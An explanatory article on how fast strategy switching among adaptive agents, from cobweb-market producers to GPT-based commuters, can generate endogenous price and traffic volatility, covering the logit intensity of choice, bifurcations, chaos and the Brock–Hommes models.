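# Fast strategy switching among adaptive AI agents as a source of market and system volatility

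## What does it mean for agents to create volatility by switching strategies?

Traders, commuters and software agents often switch to whichever strategy has worked best recently. When many of them switch at once, they change how well that strategy works. A fast road fills up, or a popular trading rule moves the price it is meant to predict. Prices or traffic can then keep swinging even though nothing outside the group has changed. This matters particularly for AI agents because many of them run on a few shared models and may respond alike to the same information.

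The loop appeared in a small experiment. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a commute with two identical roads and 50 agents, each a separate call to a GPT language model. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters using it, so an even split gave everybody a 60-minute trip. In one version, each agent saw only its own roads and travel times from the past five days, with no traffic report. One run began with a random split of 21 to 29, which reversed the next day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 of the 50 on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. The average trip took 96 minutes in the median run, compared with about 61 if each agent had chosen by coin toss.

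Here, the *strategy* is the choice of road, a rule that an agent can adopt and drop. In a market, it might be a forecasting rule or a trading style. *Fitness* is the score agents use to compare strategies. It is usually recent profit, but on these roads it is recent travel time. Congestion produces *negative feedback* because a road gets slower as more agents choose it.

Asset markets often show *positive feedback*, in which expecting a higher price pushes the price up. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a laboratory market with this property for language models. Today's price equals the average forecast of the next price plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05 to allow for 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the *fundamental price*, the discounted value of the asset's expected future income. If everyone forecasts 70, the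 price is about 69.5, so a forecast well above the fundamental price turns out to be nearly correct when everyone shares it.

*Endogenous volatility* is fluctuation that agents produce by interacting with each other. It is usually contrasted with fluctuation caused by news. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) sets out as a benchmark the efficient-market view, in which rational traders have already built everything they know into the price, so only unexpected news about fundamentals can move it. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between physical systems, which follow external laws, and economies, where the agents' beliefs and actions generate the next state. In a model, it is easy to test whether volatility is endogenous by removing every outside shock and checking whether the fluctuation continues. The two sources are much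 harder to separate in a real market, because news arrives all day and switching may amplify a swing that news began.

### The logit rule and the intensity of choice

How far a population moves when one strategy pulls ahead depends on how its members choose. A common assumption in switching models is the logit rule:

share using strategy i = exp(β × fitness of i) / sum over all strategies j of exp(β × fitness of j)

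The parameter β is the *intensity of choice*, which determines how strongly a fitness advantage attracts agents. With only two strategies, the better one's share is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in fitness. If the fitnesses are 1.0 and 0.8, then at β = 0 agents ignore the difference and split evenly. The better strategy gets 55% of the agents at β = 1, 88% at β = 10, and more than 99.9% at β = 50.

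The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of fitness. If a modeller counts profit in cents instead of dollars, β must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour. How strongly agents favour the fitter strategy depends on β multiplied by the typical fitness gap between strategies.

Economists read β in two ways. One reading treats it as a measure of noise in individual choice. In the theory of the economist Daniel McFadden, which *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018) applies to large markets, each agent adds a private random term to a value that all agents share, and picks the option with the highest total. A high β means that the random term hardly matters, so everyone makes the same choice. Hommes uses the other reading, in which β measures how fast producers switch between forecasting methods. (He and William Brock had shown in 1997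 that raising β can turn a steady market chaotic.)

Both readings use the same formula, but frequent switching does not by itself create volatility. Ezaki and colleagues also tested simple logit learners on their roads. They set β at about 0.10 per minute, so an agent chose a road it believed to be 10 minutes quicker 73% of the time. Without traffic reports, about half of the learners changed roads each day, but their moves largely cancelled out, and the average deviation from an even split was only 6 percentage points. The researchers then gave every learner the same daily report of both travel times without changing β. The average deviation rose to 44 points and the traffic oscillated. Frequent switching is therefore harmless as long as it goes in both directions, but a high β becomes dangerous when agents also compare similar scores, because they then move together.

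### From a steady state to chaos

A joint move can correct an imbalance or overshoot it. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a model that shows the difference clearly. A very large number of commuters divide between two routes, and the delay on each route is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share on route 1, and b the share at which both routes have the same delay. Each day the commuters multiply the odds of taking route 1, x / (1 − x), by exp(−a(x − b)), following a standard learning algorithm called the multiplicative weights rule. When route 1 is too full, x exceeds b and the odds fall. The parameter a combines the total traffic with the learning rate, and plays much the same role as β.

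The point x = b is a *steady state*, meaning that x stays there if nothing disturbs it. It is *stable* if small deviations from it shrink from day to day, and unstable if they grow. Close to b, the deviation is multiplied each day by 1 − a × b × (1 − b). If the routes are identical, b = 0.5. At a = 6 the multiplier is then −0.5, so a surplus of 4 percentage points on route 1 becomes a shortage of 2, then a surplus of 1, and dies out. At a = 10 the multiplier is −1.5, so a surplus of 1 point becomes a shortage of 1.5 and then a surplus of about 2.25. The swings grow until they settle into a two-day cycle, with about 14% of commuters on route 1 one day and 86% the next.

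A *bifurcation* is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour when a parameter passes a critical value. With identical routes, one happens at a = 8, where the multiplier reaches −1. This bifurcation is a *period doubling*, because a pattern that used to repeat every day now repeats every two. Increasing a further only widens the cycle. With unequal routes, at b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues found that increasing a produced a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and eventually no regular cycle.

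*Chaos* is bounded, irregular motion from a fixed rule, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow. It needs no randomness. For example, when b = 0.7 and a = 16, two populations that start with 20.0% and 20.1% of commuters on route 1 have shares of 44% and 42% after seven days, 54% and 45% after eleven days, and 47% and 92% after sixteen days. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average exponential rate, over an endless run, at which a vanishingly small gap between two paths widens. In the example, the gap grew almost a hundredfold in the first eleven days, an average exponential rate of about 0.4 per day. A positive exponent usually indicates chaos when the motion stays within bounds. A negative exponent means that neighbouring paths converge.

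Proofs often use another definition, *Li–Yorke chaos*, which requires an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which produce paths that keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. Chotibut and colleagues proved that their model has this property for every b other than 0.5, once a is large enough. They showed that the model has a cycle of length three, which implies Li–Yorke chaos by a known theorem.

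Such a proof does not show how common the irregular paths are. At b = 0.7 and a = 20, for instance, the model has a three-day cycle in which about 13%, 100% and 97% of commuters take route 1, and paths that begin near this cycle settle into it. The model is Li–Yorke chaotic at these values, but traffic could still follow a regular pattern for years.

### Three senses of "individually sensible"

Agents can create this volatility while acting sensibly, at least in the simplest sense of choosing what recently did better. The logit rule makes them more likely to choose that option, and at a very high β they almost always do. Similarly, on an average day, 96% of the GPT agents that received no traffic report took the road that had been less crowded the day before.

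Another sense is having low *regret*. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) describes regret as how "sorry" a decision-maker is, in retrospect, not to have followed the best option. Formally, it is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option over the same period. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Following recent payoffs can fail this test badly. If 48 of 50 agents switch roads together every day, each of the 48 spends 96.8 minutes on every trip. An agent that had stayed on one road would have alternated between 96.8 and 23.2 minutes, for an average of 60 (ignoring the small effect of its own car). The regret is about 37 minutes a day, and it never shrinks. Chotibut and colleagues proved more generally that, in their model, the long-run average regret equals the total traffic times the average squared distance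 of x from b, so regret persists as long as the traffic swings.

Low regret does not guarantee stable play. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed games with six agents, each with two options, in which play is chaotic even though average regret falls at the best possible rate. The result also holds for *swap regret*, a stricter measure of how much an agent would have gained by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. Low regret does not even rule out obvious mistakes. In other games, Piliouras and colleagues found no-regret algorithms, hand-picked for the purpose, that lead every agent in every round to play a strategy that is worse than some alternative no matter what the others do.

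In the most demanding sense, agents anticipate what others will do. Under the strict version, which economists call *rational expectations*, agents know how the market sets its price, and their forecasts are right on average. Even then, the price need not match fundamentals. In the laboratory market that Saxena and colleagues used, the price can exceed its fundamental value of 60 by a gap that grows 5% each period and still satisfy rational expectations, as long as everyone expects the growth to continue.

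A looser version only requires an agent to guess at others' moves and act on that guess, which may be wrong. In another condition, Ezaki and colleagues broadcast which road had been less crowded and warned that many drivers would see this and switch to it. About 96% of the agents then crowded onto one road and stayed there. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 if it alone had switched. The agents' stated reasons mostly mentioned other drivers, though such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its choice. Trips took about as long as they did for the agents that swung back and forth, but regret was nearly twice as large because a much faster road was available every day. Traffic was also almost perfectly steady, so the absence of volatility does not show that agents are choosing well.

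### Which AI agents

Some of these agents are learning algorithms with explicit update rules, like the one the commuters follow in the model of Chotibut and colleagues. Because the rule is a formula, a mathematician can derive how the whole population will move, and small differences in the formula can change the result. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) places the commuters' rule and the plain logit rule in one family, with a parameter for how quickly past costs fade. A high intensity of choice leads only to a two-day cycle if just yesterday's costs count, but it leads to chaos if past costs never fade and the routes are unequal.

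Others are language-model agents, which change their approach by reasoning over past results. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding program has to supply the history as text. How the program presents that history affects how steady the agents are. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested eight ways of presenting the history of a repeated routing game. Play was steadier when agents read about their regret instead of their raw payoffs, and when they read less about what others had done. Play was closer to equilibrium when they read a summary instead of the full transcript.

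Language-model agents switch strategies in markets. Saxena and colleagues found that advanced models keep to the fundamental price when they trade with models like themselves, but follow trends when they trade with trend-followers. In a year-long stock-market simulation, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents changed trading style only partly as behavioural finance predicts. Nobody sets a β for such agents, so researchers have to estimate it from the agents' choices. The agents also have no known update formula from which to prove chaos, and a model's answers can vary from one call to the next. Experiments can show that a population of language-model agents swings widely, but a proof like that of Chotibut and colleagues would require a much simpler model of how the agents choose.

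## How can sensible switching make a steady market chaotic?

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) proves that switching between forecasts can unsettle a market. It builds on the *cobweb model*, which economists have long used to explain price cycles in hogs and corn. The good takes one period to produce and can't be stored, so producers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. They can choose between a crude forecast that is free and an accurate one that costs money. Producers tend to pick whichever forecast earned more last period, and the *intensity of choice*, β, measures how strongly they favor it. The price settles down when β is low, but when β is high it can fluctuate forever, even without bad harvests or changes in taste.

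### The market and its two forecasts

Demand and supply are straight lines. Consumers buy A − d × price, so d measures how much demand drops when the price rises by 1. Growing a quantity q costs q² / (2s), and a producer who wants the highest expected profit therefore grows s × forecast. In a later exposition of the model, Hommes uses d = 0.5 and s = 1.35. If A is 3.7, the two lines cross at a price of 2, where producers grow 2.7 units and consumers buy 2.7. (A different A would change the price level but not the fluctuations around it.)

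The free forecast, called *naive*, is last period's price. If everyone uses it, this market is unstable. Suppose the price is 2.10, which is 0.10 too high. Producers expect 2.10 again and grow 0.135 units too many. Because demand responds only weakly to price, the price must fall to 1.73 before consumers will buy the extra. Producers then expect 1.73 and grow too little, and the price jumps to 2.73. Each deviation is −s/d = −2.7 times the one before, so the swings grow without limit.

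The other forecast is perfect and costs C per period. Whoever makes it has to know both lines, the last price and how many producers use each forecast. Informed producers steady the market because they grow less when they can see that naive producers are about to flood it. If n is the share of producers who are informed, supply equals demand when

A − d × pₜ = nₜ₋₁ × s × pₜ + (1 − nₜ₋₁) × s × pₜ₋₁

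The share carries the subscript t − 1 because producers pick a forecast after seeing one price and before growing the crop that sells at the next. The steady price is A / (d + s). Writing z for the deviation from it turns the equation into

zₜ = −[(1 − nₜ₋₁) × s / (d + nₜ₋₁ × s)] × zₜ₋₁

The multiplier on zₜ₋₁ is −2.7 if no producers are informed and about −0.57 if half are, in which case deviations die out.

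The shares depend on profit. An informed producer grows s × pₜ and earns (s/2) × pₜ² before paying for the forecast. A naive producer grows s × pₜ₋₁, which brings in s × pₜ₋₁ × pₜ and costs (s/2) × pₜ₋₁². The difference between these profits is a perfect square, so the net advantage of buying the forecast is

gₜ = (s/2) × (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² − C

The price change is also the naive producers' forecasting error. The perfect forecast is therefore worth its fee only when the price moves a lot. With s = 1.35 and C = 1, the break-even price change is about 1.22. The logit rule then gives the share of producers who buy the forecast for the next period:

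nₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gₜ))

The equations for z and n make up the whole model.

### When the steady state loses its stability

At the steady state both forecasts are correct, so anyone who pays for one wastes C. The share of producers who still pay is n* = 1 / (1 + exp(βC)), which is one half at β = 0 and shrinks towards zero as β rises. A small price change hardly affects this share, because the profit gap changes with the square of the price change. For example, a price change of 0.1 changes the gap by less than 0.01. The multiplier at n = n* therefore determines whether small deviations grow or shrink.

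The multiplier reaches −1 when n* = (s − d) / (2s), which is the same condition as tanh(βC/2) = d/s. Solving for β gives the critical value

β₁ = (1/C) × ln((s + d) / (s − d))

For d = 0.5, s = 1.35 and C = 1, β₁ is about 0.78, and 31% of producers are informed at that point. Below β₁, every path leads to the steady state. At β₁ the market undergoes a period-doubling bifurcation, as in the model of two identical roads, and the price begins to alternate. At β = 1 it swings 0.29 above and below the steady price. With these numbers, the two-period cycle remains stable until β is about 2.4. Hommes's simulations show further bifurcations as β rises and eventually a positive Lyapunov exponent, a sign of chaos.

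The steady state is stable at every β if C = 0. The profit gap then cannot be negative, so at least half of the producers are always informed and deviations shrink. It is also stable at every β if s is less than d, because the price then converges even when all producers are naive.

The market is steady at low β because many producers pay for a forecast that costs more than it is worth. Their forecasts keep the price steady, which lets everyone else forecast well for free. As β rises, fewer producers make this mistake, and too few remain to hold the price steady. Hommes describes the choice as one between cheap free riding and costly prediction. Naive forecasting drives the price away from its steady level because supply responds more strongly than demand. Switching determines how many producers are informed at a given moment, and when producers respond sharply to profit, very few are informed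 while the price is calm.

### A burst at β = 5

The table follows the market at β = 5 from a price of 2.10, with the share of informed producers at its steady-state value.

| Period | Price | Deviation | Net advantage of the perfect forecast | Share buying it for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 0.100 | – | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.74 | −0.263 | −0.91 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.685 | −0.39 | 12.3% |
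| 3 | 0.78 | −1.218 | 1.44 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 50.3% |
| 5 | 2.00 | −0.0004 | −1.00 | 0.7% |

In periods 1 and 2, naive producers misjudge the price by 0.36 and 0.95. These errors cost them less than the fee, so most of them stay naive and the deviation grows about 2.6-fold each time. After period 2, 12% of producers buy the forecast, which is too few to stop the next swing. The other 88% expect a price of 2.68 in period 3, but the actual price is 0.78. That error costs them 2.44, while the fee is 1.

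Nearly everyone then buys the forecast, and the price returns to within 0.001 of its steady value. The few producers who are still naive in period 4 expect 0.78 and are badly wrong again, but they save the fee, so they do almost as well as the rest. About half of the producers therefore drop the forecast straight away. Period 5 is calm, so paying for the forecast brings no benefit, and almost all of the others drop it too.

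The market is now back where it began, with nearly everyone naive and a small deviation. The deviation does not become large until period 13, when it reaches −0.84. The perfect forecast is then slightly worse value than the naive one, so only 40% of producers buy it. The price comes back more slowly this time, with deviations of 0.66 in period 14 and −0.04 in period 15. The next burst starts from this larger remaining deviation, so it arrives sooner, reaching −1.29 in period 19. The size of each burst determines how close the price gets to its steady value, which determines how long the following calm lasts. In Hommes's simulations with the same values of β, d, s and C, the pattern remains irregular.

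Individual producers do reasonably well throughout, so violent swings do not require agents who make large and persistent mistakes. Over the first 15 periods, the average producer earned about 0.8 less than one who never bought the forecast would have, a regret of roughly 0.05 per period when the normal profit is 2.7. The GPT commuters who changed roads together every day lost far more by comparison. A producer who never bought the forecast would have earned 7.9 more than one who always bought it, ignoring the effect of a single producer on the price, so nobody has a private reason to keep buying it for the market's sake.

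### The homoclinic orbit and the theorem

The path in the table leaves the neighbourhood of the steady state and comes back, so it nearly forms a closed loop. A *homoclinic orbit* is a path that closes the loop exactly, because it approaches the steady state both forwards and backwards in time.

Above β₁, the steady state is a *saddle*, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. It attracts every point at which the price is exactly 2, whatever the share of informed producers, because the naive forecast is then correct and the price does not move. It repels other prices nearby. The steady state's *stable manifold* is the set of points whose paths lead into it, and its *unstable manifold* is the set of points on paths leading out of it. A homoclinic orbit passes through points where the two manifolds meet away from the steady state. If they cross at an angle, one crossing implies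 infinitely many more, and the curves fold into a tangle in which nearby paths separate. Henri Poincaré noticed this complexity in 1890 while studying how three bodies move under gravity.

In the cobweb market, a higher β makes more producers switch to the perfect forecast at the peak of a burst, so the price lands closer to 2. This moves the unstable manifold towards the stable one. Using results on such near-meetings, Hommes and Brock proved that if s is greater than d and C is greater than 0, the model has strange attractors for a set of β values of *positive Lebesgue measure*, which means the values have a total length greater than zero, so they are not just isolated points. A *strange attractor* is a bounded set of intricate shape that draws in paths from a region of starting points, and on which the motion is chaotic.

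Many paths settle into this chaos because it lies on an attractor, whereas Li–Yorke chaos may involve only exceptional starting points. The theorem does not cover every high β or identify a particular value that produces chaos, so the evidence at β = 5 is numerical. Hommes's simulations suggest that almost all starting points lead to the same strange attractor.

In *Homoclinic bifurcations in heterogeneous market models*, Foroni and Gardini (2003) found both possibilities in a variant of the model. For some values of β, the chaotic paths lay only on the boundary between two sets of starting points, and almost every other path settled into a simple cycle. A homoclinic bifurcation of the steady state then produced a chaotic attractor suddenly, rather than through a series of period doublings.

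### What happens when β is infinite

At infinite β, all producers pick the more profitable forecast, however small the difference. Without noise, every path then ends at the steady state. If the price starts again at 2.10 with everyone naive, the next deviations are −0.27, 0.73 and −1.97. The last price change is 2.70, well above the break-even change of 1.22, so everyone buys the forecast and the price goes to exactly 2. Everyone then returns to the naive forecast, which is now exactly right. The steady state is still unstable, but the price stays at 2 because there is no noise to disturb it.

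When β is high but finite, the few producers who remain naive after a burst keep the price slightly away from 2. Their share is roughly exp(−β × g), so a higher β leaves a much smaller deviation, which takes longer to grow back. The calm therefore lengthens as β rises and never ends at infinite β. At β = 50, the same starting point leads to a burst of 1.97 and then nearly 280 quiet periods.

A little noise shortens the calm. If a demand shock leaves the price 0.001 away from 2, price changes in a fully naive market grow large enough in only seven periods for everyone to buy the forecast. Small shocks in every period therefore produce repeated, irregular bursts.

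This volatility is not endogenous by the strict test, because it stops when the outside shocks stop. But the burst after a shock of 0.001 is about a thousand times larger than the shock, and smaller shocks would delay the bursts without making them much milder. The resulting prices look much like those of a noise-free market at a high, finite β. A record of calm spells and sudden bursts would therefore not be enough to tell whether outside shocks were necessary, even if switching produced nearly all of the movement.

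### Which assumptions matter

Any positive cost makes the steady state unstable once β is high enough, but a lower cost raises the β required. If β stays at 5 and the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the critical value rises to 7.8 and the price settles. When price deviations are measured in units of √C, the cost appears in the equations only in the product βC. A market with C = 0.01 and β = 500 therefore follows the same pattern as the one in the table, with swings a tenth as large. Making accurate forecasts cheaper thus either steadies this market or shrinks its swings.

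The instability remains even if producers judge forecasts by a weighted average of past profits instead of a single period's profit. At the steady state, paying the fee has gained them nothing in any past period, so the average advantage of the perfect forecast is still −C and the critical β is unchanged. The equations are harder to analyse away from the steady state, but Hommes reports that simulations behave similarly.

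Memory inside the forecasting rules matters more. *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) adds a third rule, a weighted average of past prices in which each price counts μ times as much as the price after it. If this rule is also free, then at high β about half of the producers near the steady state use it and half use the naive rule. The steady state can then remain stable however high β becomes, provided s/d is below 2 and μ exceeds s/d − 1.

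This does not stabilize the market in the table, where s/d is 2.7, because half of its producers would still be naive, and they alone would multiply each deviation by −1.35. Branch also showed that even a small fee for the averaging rule brings the instability back, because producers with a high enough β switch to the naive rule. If everyone had to use the averaging rule, a μ above 0.46 would stabilize the market in the table.

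For chaos to arise, the market therefore has to be unstable when everyone uses the *cheapest* rule. A steadying rule that costs more cannot prevent this instability, because producers stop using it when the price is calm. *Rational Routes to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1995), an earlier version of the paper, states more generally that at least one rule must push the price towards its steady value and at least one must push it away.

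The result does not depend on perfect foresight, which looks like the least believable assumption because an informed producer has to know what everyone else believes. In Foroni and Gardini's variant, the expensive forecast is just the steady price, which a producer can work out from the demand and supply lines alone. Straight lines are not essential either. *Heterogeneous beliefs and the non-linear cobweb model* (Goeree and Hommes, 1997) extended the analysis to curved demand and supply, with similar results.

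Chaos can also arise without the logit rule. Waters (2008), in *Chaos in the Cobweb Model with a New Learning Dynamic*, used a switching rule based on work by George Brown, John von Neumann and John Nash, and found strange attractors over the same range of parameters as earlier studies. Unlike the models in those studies, this one also has steady states in which a single forecast dominates.

### Producers who look ahead

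A more serious objection is that the producers look ahead when they decide how much to grow, but select a forecast using last period's profits. A sophisticated producer should notice that those profits are a poor guide and ask which forecast will be profitable next period. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, rebuilt the model to see whether choosing forecasts this way would stop the fluctuations.

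They began with producers who know exactly what each forecast will earn in the coming period. The critical β does not change, because near the steady state paying for the forecast brings no benefit next period, just as it brought none last period, so producers still give it up. Above the critical value, though, the price now settles into a two-period cycle no matter how high β is. In the market from the table, at β = 5, it would alternate between 0.56 above and 0.56 below its steady value, with 31% of producers informed. Producers who choose by past earnings create deviations of more than 1.2 at the same β. At infinite β, the widest possible range of prices is d/s times the range with those backward-looking producers, or 37% of it in this market.

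Chaos disappears because producers anticipate large errors. Some of them buy the perfect forecast in time, which limits the price change and makes the forecast less valuable to the rest. At infinite β, this can leave the price change at exactly the size that makes both forecasts equally profitable, so some producers use each one. Because the whole population never switches to the perfect forecast at once, the price swings less widely but also doesn't return close to its steady value.

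In this version, producers who already know their future profits could work out the future price and would not need to pay for a forecast. Brock and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining an expert manager who announces the profits in advance and keeps an undisclosed fee. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim it is realistic.

Brock and colleagues also studied producers who are less skilled at looking ahead. A producer who hires the manager is still promised the correct profit, but one who doesn't estimates profit by assuming that the price will stay the same. After a high price this estimate is too optimistic, so too many producers remain naive and the next price falls steeply. Almost everyone may then switch to the manager, which sends the price back towards its steady value. In simulations, chaos returned, though it needed a higher β than in the original model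 and the swings were smaller. For infinite β, they proved that this market has infinitely many homoclinic points once s/d exceeds a certain value above 1.

Looking ahead therefore reduces the swings in this market without making the steady state stable. But Brock and colleagues conjectured that it could make the swings larger in asset markets, because feedback there is positive.

A regular two-period cycle should also attract producers who can exploit it, since the price two periods back predicts the current price exactly. Brock and colleagues added this rule to a market with s/d = 5 and producers who know their future profits. When the rule cost less than the perfect forecast but was not free, it almost entirely replaced the perfect forecast, and the cycle shrank but did not disappear. When the rule was free, the market moved to a smaller three-period cycle. Adding free rules based on the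 prices three and then four periods back led to four-period and then five-period cycles, each smaller than the last. A further rule based on the price five periods back made the price steady.

When agents use that many free rules, the population behaves as if it were forecasting from an average of past prices. This steadies the price, as Branch's averaging rule also can. In both cases, variety among the agents helps only if the steadier rules cost no more than the naive one.

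Brock and colleagues also proved that a single producer could generate the same prices as the whole switching population. This producer chooses the probability that its forecast shows the next price instead of the last one, and pays more for a higher probability. For each β and C, there is a cost schedule that makes the two markets identical. An investigator therefore cannot tell from prices alone whether many agents are switching strategies or one is adjusting how much it spends on prediction, and would need data on which forecasts the agents use.

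### If β itself changes

All of these results treat β as a fixed number. In *The limit distribution of evolving strategies in financial markets*, Chiarella and Di Guilmi (2015) let it vary over time with the performance of each strategy. They used *maximum entropy inference*, which finds the most even spread of agents across strategies that fits the available information. This gives an exponential formula like the logit rule, but β is now calculated within the model. The approach changed the pattern of switching in their simulations of an asset-pricing model, but those simulations do not establish what would happen in the cobweb market.

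In the cobweb equations, a price at its steady value stays there, whatever share of producers is informed. Whether small deviations grow therefore depends only on the value of β when the market is calm. In the market from the table, the steady state is unstable if that value is above 0.78, even if β is much lower during bursts. A low β during bursts would leave more producers naive at the peak, so the price would return less closely to its steady value and the next burst would come sooner. If β were below 0.78 whenever the market was calm, small deviations would die out and the price could settle.

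## Does switching also unsettle asset prices?

The cobweb market has negative feedback, because producers who expect a high price grow more and push it down. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, applied the same switching mechanism to a share market, where the feedback is positive. A high β can make the price unstable there too. The cobweb price jumps from one side of its steady value to the other, while a share price can stay above its fundamental value for many periods and then crash. Some versions of the share market also become unstable when every forecast is free, whereas the two-forecast cobweb market cannot.

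### How the market sets the price

Traders choose between a safe asset that pays interest r and a risky share that pays an uncertain dividend. Let R = 1 + r. The share's *excess return* is its next price plus the dividend, minus R times its current price. Each trader demands

number of shares = expected excess return / (a × σ²)

where a measures the trader's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance that all traders expect. A trader who expects a negative excess return sells short, which means selling borrowed shares in order to buy them back later.

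In the simplest version there are no outside shares, so purchases and short sales must cancel. This gives the pricing rule of Saxena and colleagues' laboratory market, the average forecast of the next price plus dividend, divided by R, except that the average now depends on how many traders use each forecast. All traders know the fundamental price and agree about dividends. They disagree only about x, the deviation of the price from its fundamental value:

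R × xₜ = sum over all types of (share of type × its forecast of xₜ₊₁)

Each type forecasts g × xₜ₋₁ + b, where g is a trend and b is a bias. The forecast uses xₜ₋₁ because traders make it before they know today's price. Fundamentalists have g = b = 0, so they expect the price to return to its fundamental value immediately.

Fitness is the profit realised in the last period:

fitness = (xₜ − R × xₜ₋₁) × (forecast of xₜ − R × xₜ₋₁) / (a × σ²) − cost of the forecast

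The first bracket is the excess return, and the second, divided by a × σ², is the number of shares held. The logit rule uses fitness to set the fraction of traders using each strategy in the next period. The parameter values below come from Hommes, and the calculations set a × σ² to 1.

### Fundamentalists against trend followers

In the simplest case, fundamentalists pay a fee C for their research, and trend followers forecast g × xₜ₋₁ for free. With g = 1.2, R = 1.1 and C = 1, the deviation is multiplied each period by 1.2/1.1 times the share of trend followers, so it grows when more than 11 in 12 traders follow the trend.

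Close to the fundamental price, the fee decides the shares, as it did in the cobweb market. The share of trend followers is 1 / (1 + exp(−βC)), and it passes 11/12 at

β = (1/C) × ln(R / (g − R)) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40

(Hommes gives 2.37.) The market then undergoes a *pitchfork bifurcation*, in which the steady state becomes unstable and two new ones appear, one on each side. The price settles permanently above or below its fundamental value, depending on where it started. At β = 3, it settles 1.29 away from that value. Fundamentalists profit from shorting the overpriced share, because its price has stopped rising and it earns less than the interest rate. But they make only 0.18 per period, far less than the fee, so most traders keep following the trend.

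The new steady states move further from the fundamental price as β rises. At a β of about 3.33, they lose their stability in a *Hopf bifurcation*, in which a steady state gives way to a cycle around it. Suppose β is 3.6, the price is 1.0 above its fundamental value, and the deviation has been growing by about 5% per period. About 97% of traders follow the trend, and the deviation reaches 1.88 after 15 periods. Fundamentalists then earn about 0.4 more than trend followers before the fee, which attracts just enough traders to stop the rise. Once the price stops rising, trend followers lose more, so more of them switch strategies and the price falls faster. Five periods after the peak, only 6% of traders follow the trend and the deviation is 0.05. With the price so close to its fundamental value, paying the fee again brings no benefit. Traders return to trend following, and the deviation takes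 about 70 periods to grow back to 1.0.

Hommes's simulations show chaos at higher β, but exactly where it begins is uncertain. Hommes calls the noise-free price at β = 3.6 chaotic, while *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008) describes the motion at the same parameter values as quasi-periodic, meaning it never repeats exactly but lacks the sensitivity to initial conditions that defines chaos. In both accounts, one cycle lies above the fundamental price and another below it, and small random shocks move the price between them.

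Deviations can persist in this example only if fundamentalists pay a fee for their research. The deviation grows by at most 9% per period, less than the 10% interest rate, so an overpriced share always earns less than the safe asset. Fundamentalists therefore always earn more than trend followers before the fee. If their research were free, at least half of the traders would be fundamentalists, and every deviation would shrink by at least 45% per period.

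### Adding optimists and pessimists

The next case has no fees, and interest is again 10%. Optimists always expect a price 0.2 above the fundamental value, pessimists expect one 0.2 below it, and fundamentalists expect the price to equal it.

If the share has just earned more than the interest rate, optimists have made the most money. Other traders join them and the price goes up. But a high price has to keep rising to beat the interest rate, and optimists can't push it above 0.2/1.1. When it stops rising they lose money, and traders move towards pessimism. For small deviations, the price follows

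R × xₜ ≈ (β × V / (a × σ²)) × (xₜ₋₁ − R × xₜ₋₂)

where V is the variance of the biases, here (0.2² + 0.2² + 0) / 3, or about 0.027. Swings die out if β × V / (a × σ²) is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. This puts the Hopf bifurcation at β = 37.5, close to the 37.4 that Hommes reports. The price then cycles around its fundamental value, with each swing taking about six periods at first. The critical β is much higher than 2.40 mainly because the profits at stake are smaller. Biases of 0.2 create profit differences of around 0.04, compared with a fee of 1 in the previous case.

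Hommes found no chaos in this market at any β. Brock and Hommes showed that as β goes to infinity, the price approaches a four-period cycle in which it spends two periods 0.18 above its fundamental value and two periods 0.18 below.

The cycle produces regret because a trader would earn more by sticking with one rule than by always switching to the rule that did best last period. At infinite β, all traders hold the same view in each period, so nobody takes the other side of a trade and everyone earns nothing. A single trader too small to affect the price would earn an average of 0.04 per period by sticking with any one of the three rules.

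### Four types and chaos

The third case combines trends with biases and lowers the interest rate to 1%. All four rules are free:

| Type | Forecast of the next deviation |
|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | 0 |
| Optimistic trend follower | 0.9 × last deviation + 0.2 |
| Pessimistic trend follower | 0.9 × last deviation − 0.2 |
| Pure trend follower | 1.01 × last deviation |

The variance of the biases is now 0.02, and the steady state loses its stability in a Hopf bifurcation at β = 50, as the formula for biased traders predicts. Just above this threshold the price cycles. The trends lengthen these first cycles to about 11 periods but do not change the threshold. At higher β the cycle breaks up into a strange attractor, which Hommes illustrates at β = 90.5. The price stays near its fundamental value for a while, then rises in a bubble or falls into a slump, and suddenly returns. Hommes and Wagener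 attribute the cycles to the opposite biases and the irregularity to the trends.

A share can stay mispriced for long periods while its next price move remains hard to forecast. Hommes tried to forecast returns by searching past prices for patterns like the latest one and averaging what came next. This worked well when the market was purely chaotic, but its accuracy fell quickly as he added small random shocks. The returns also had almost no correlation with earlier returns.

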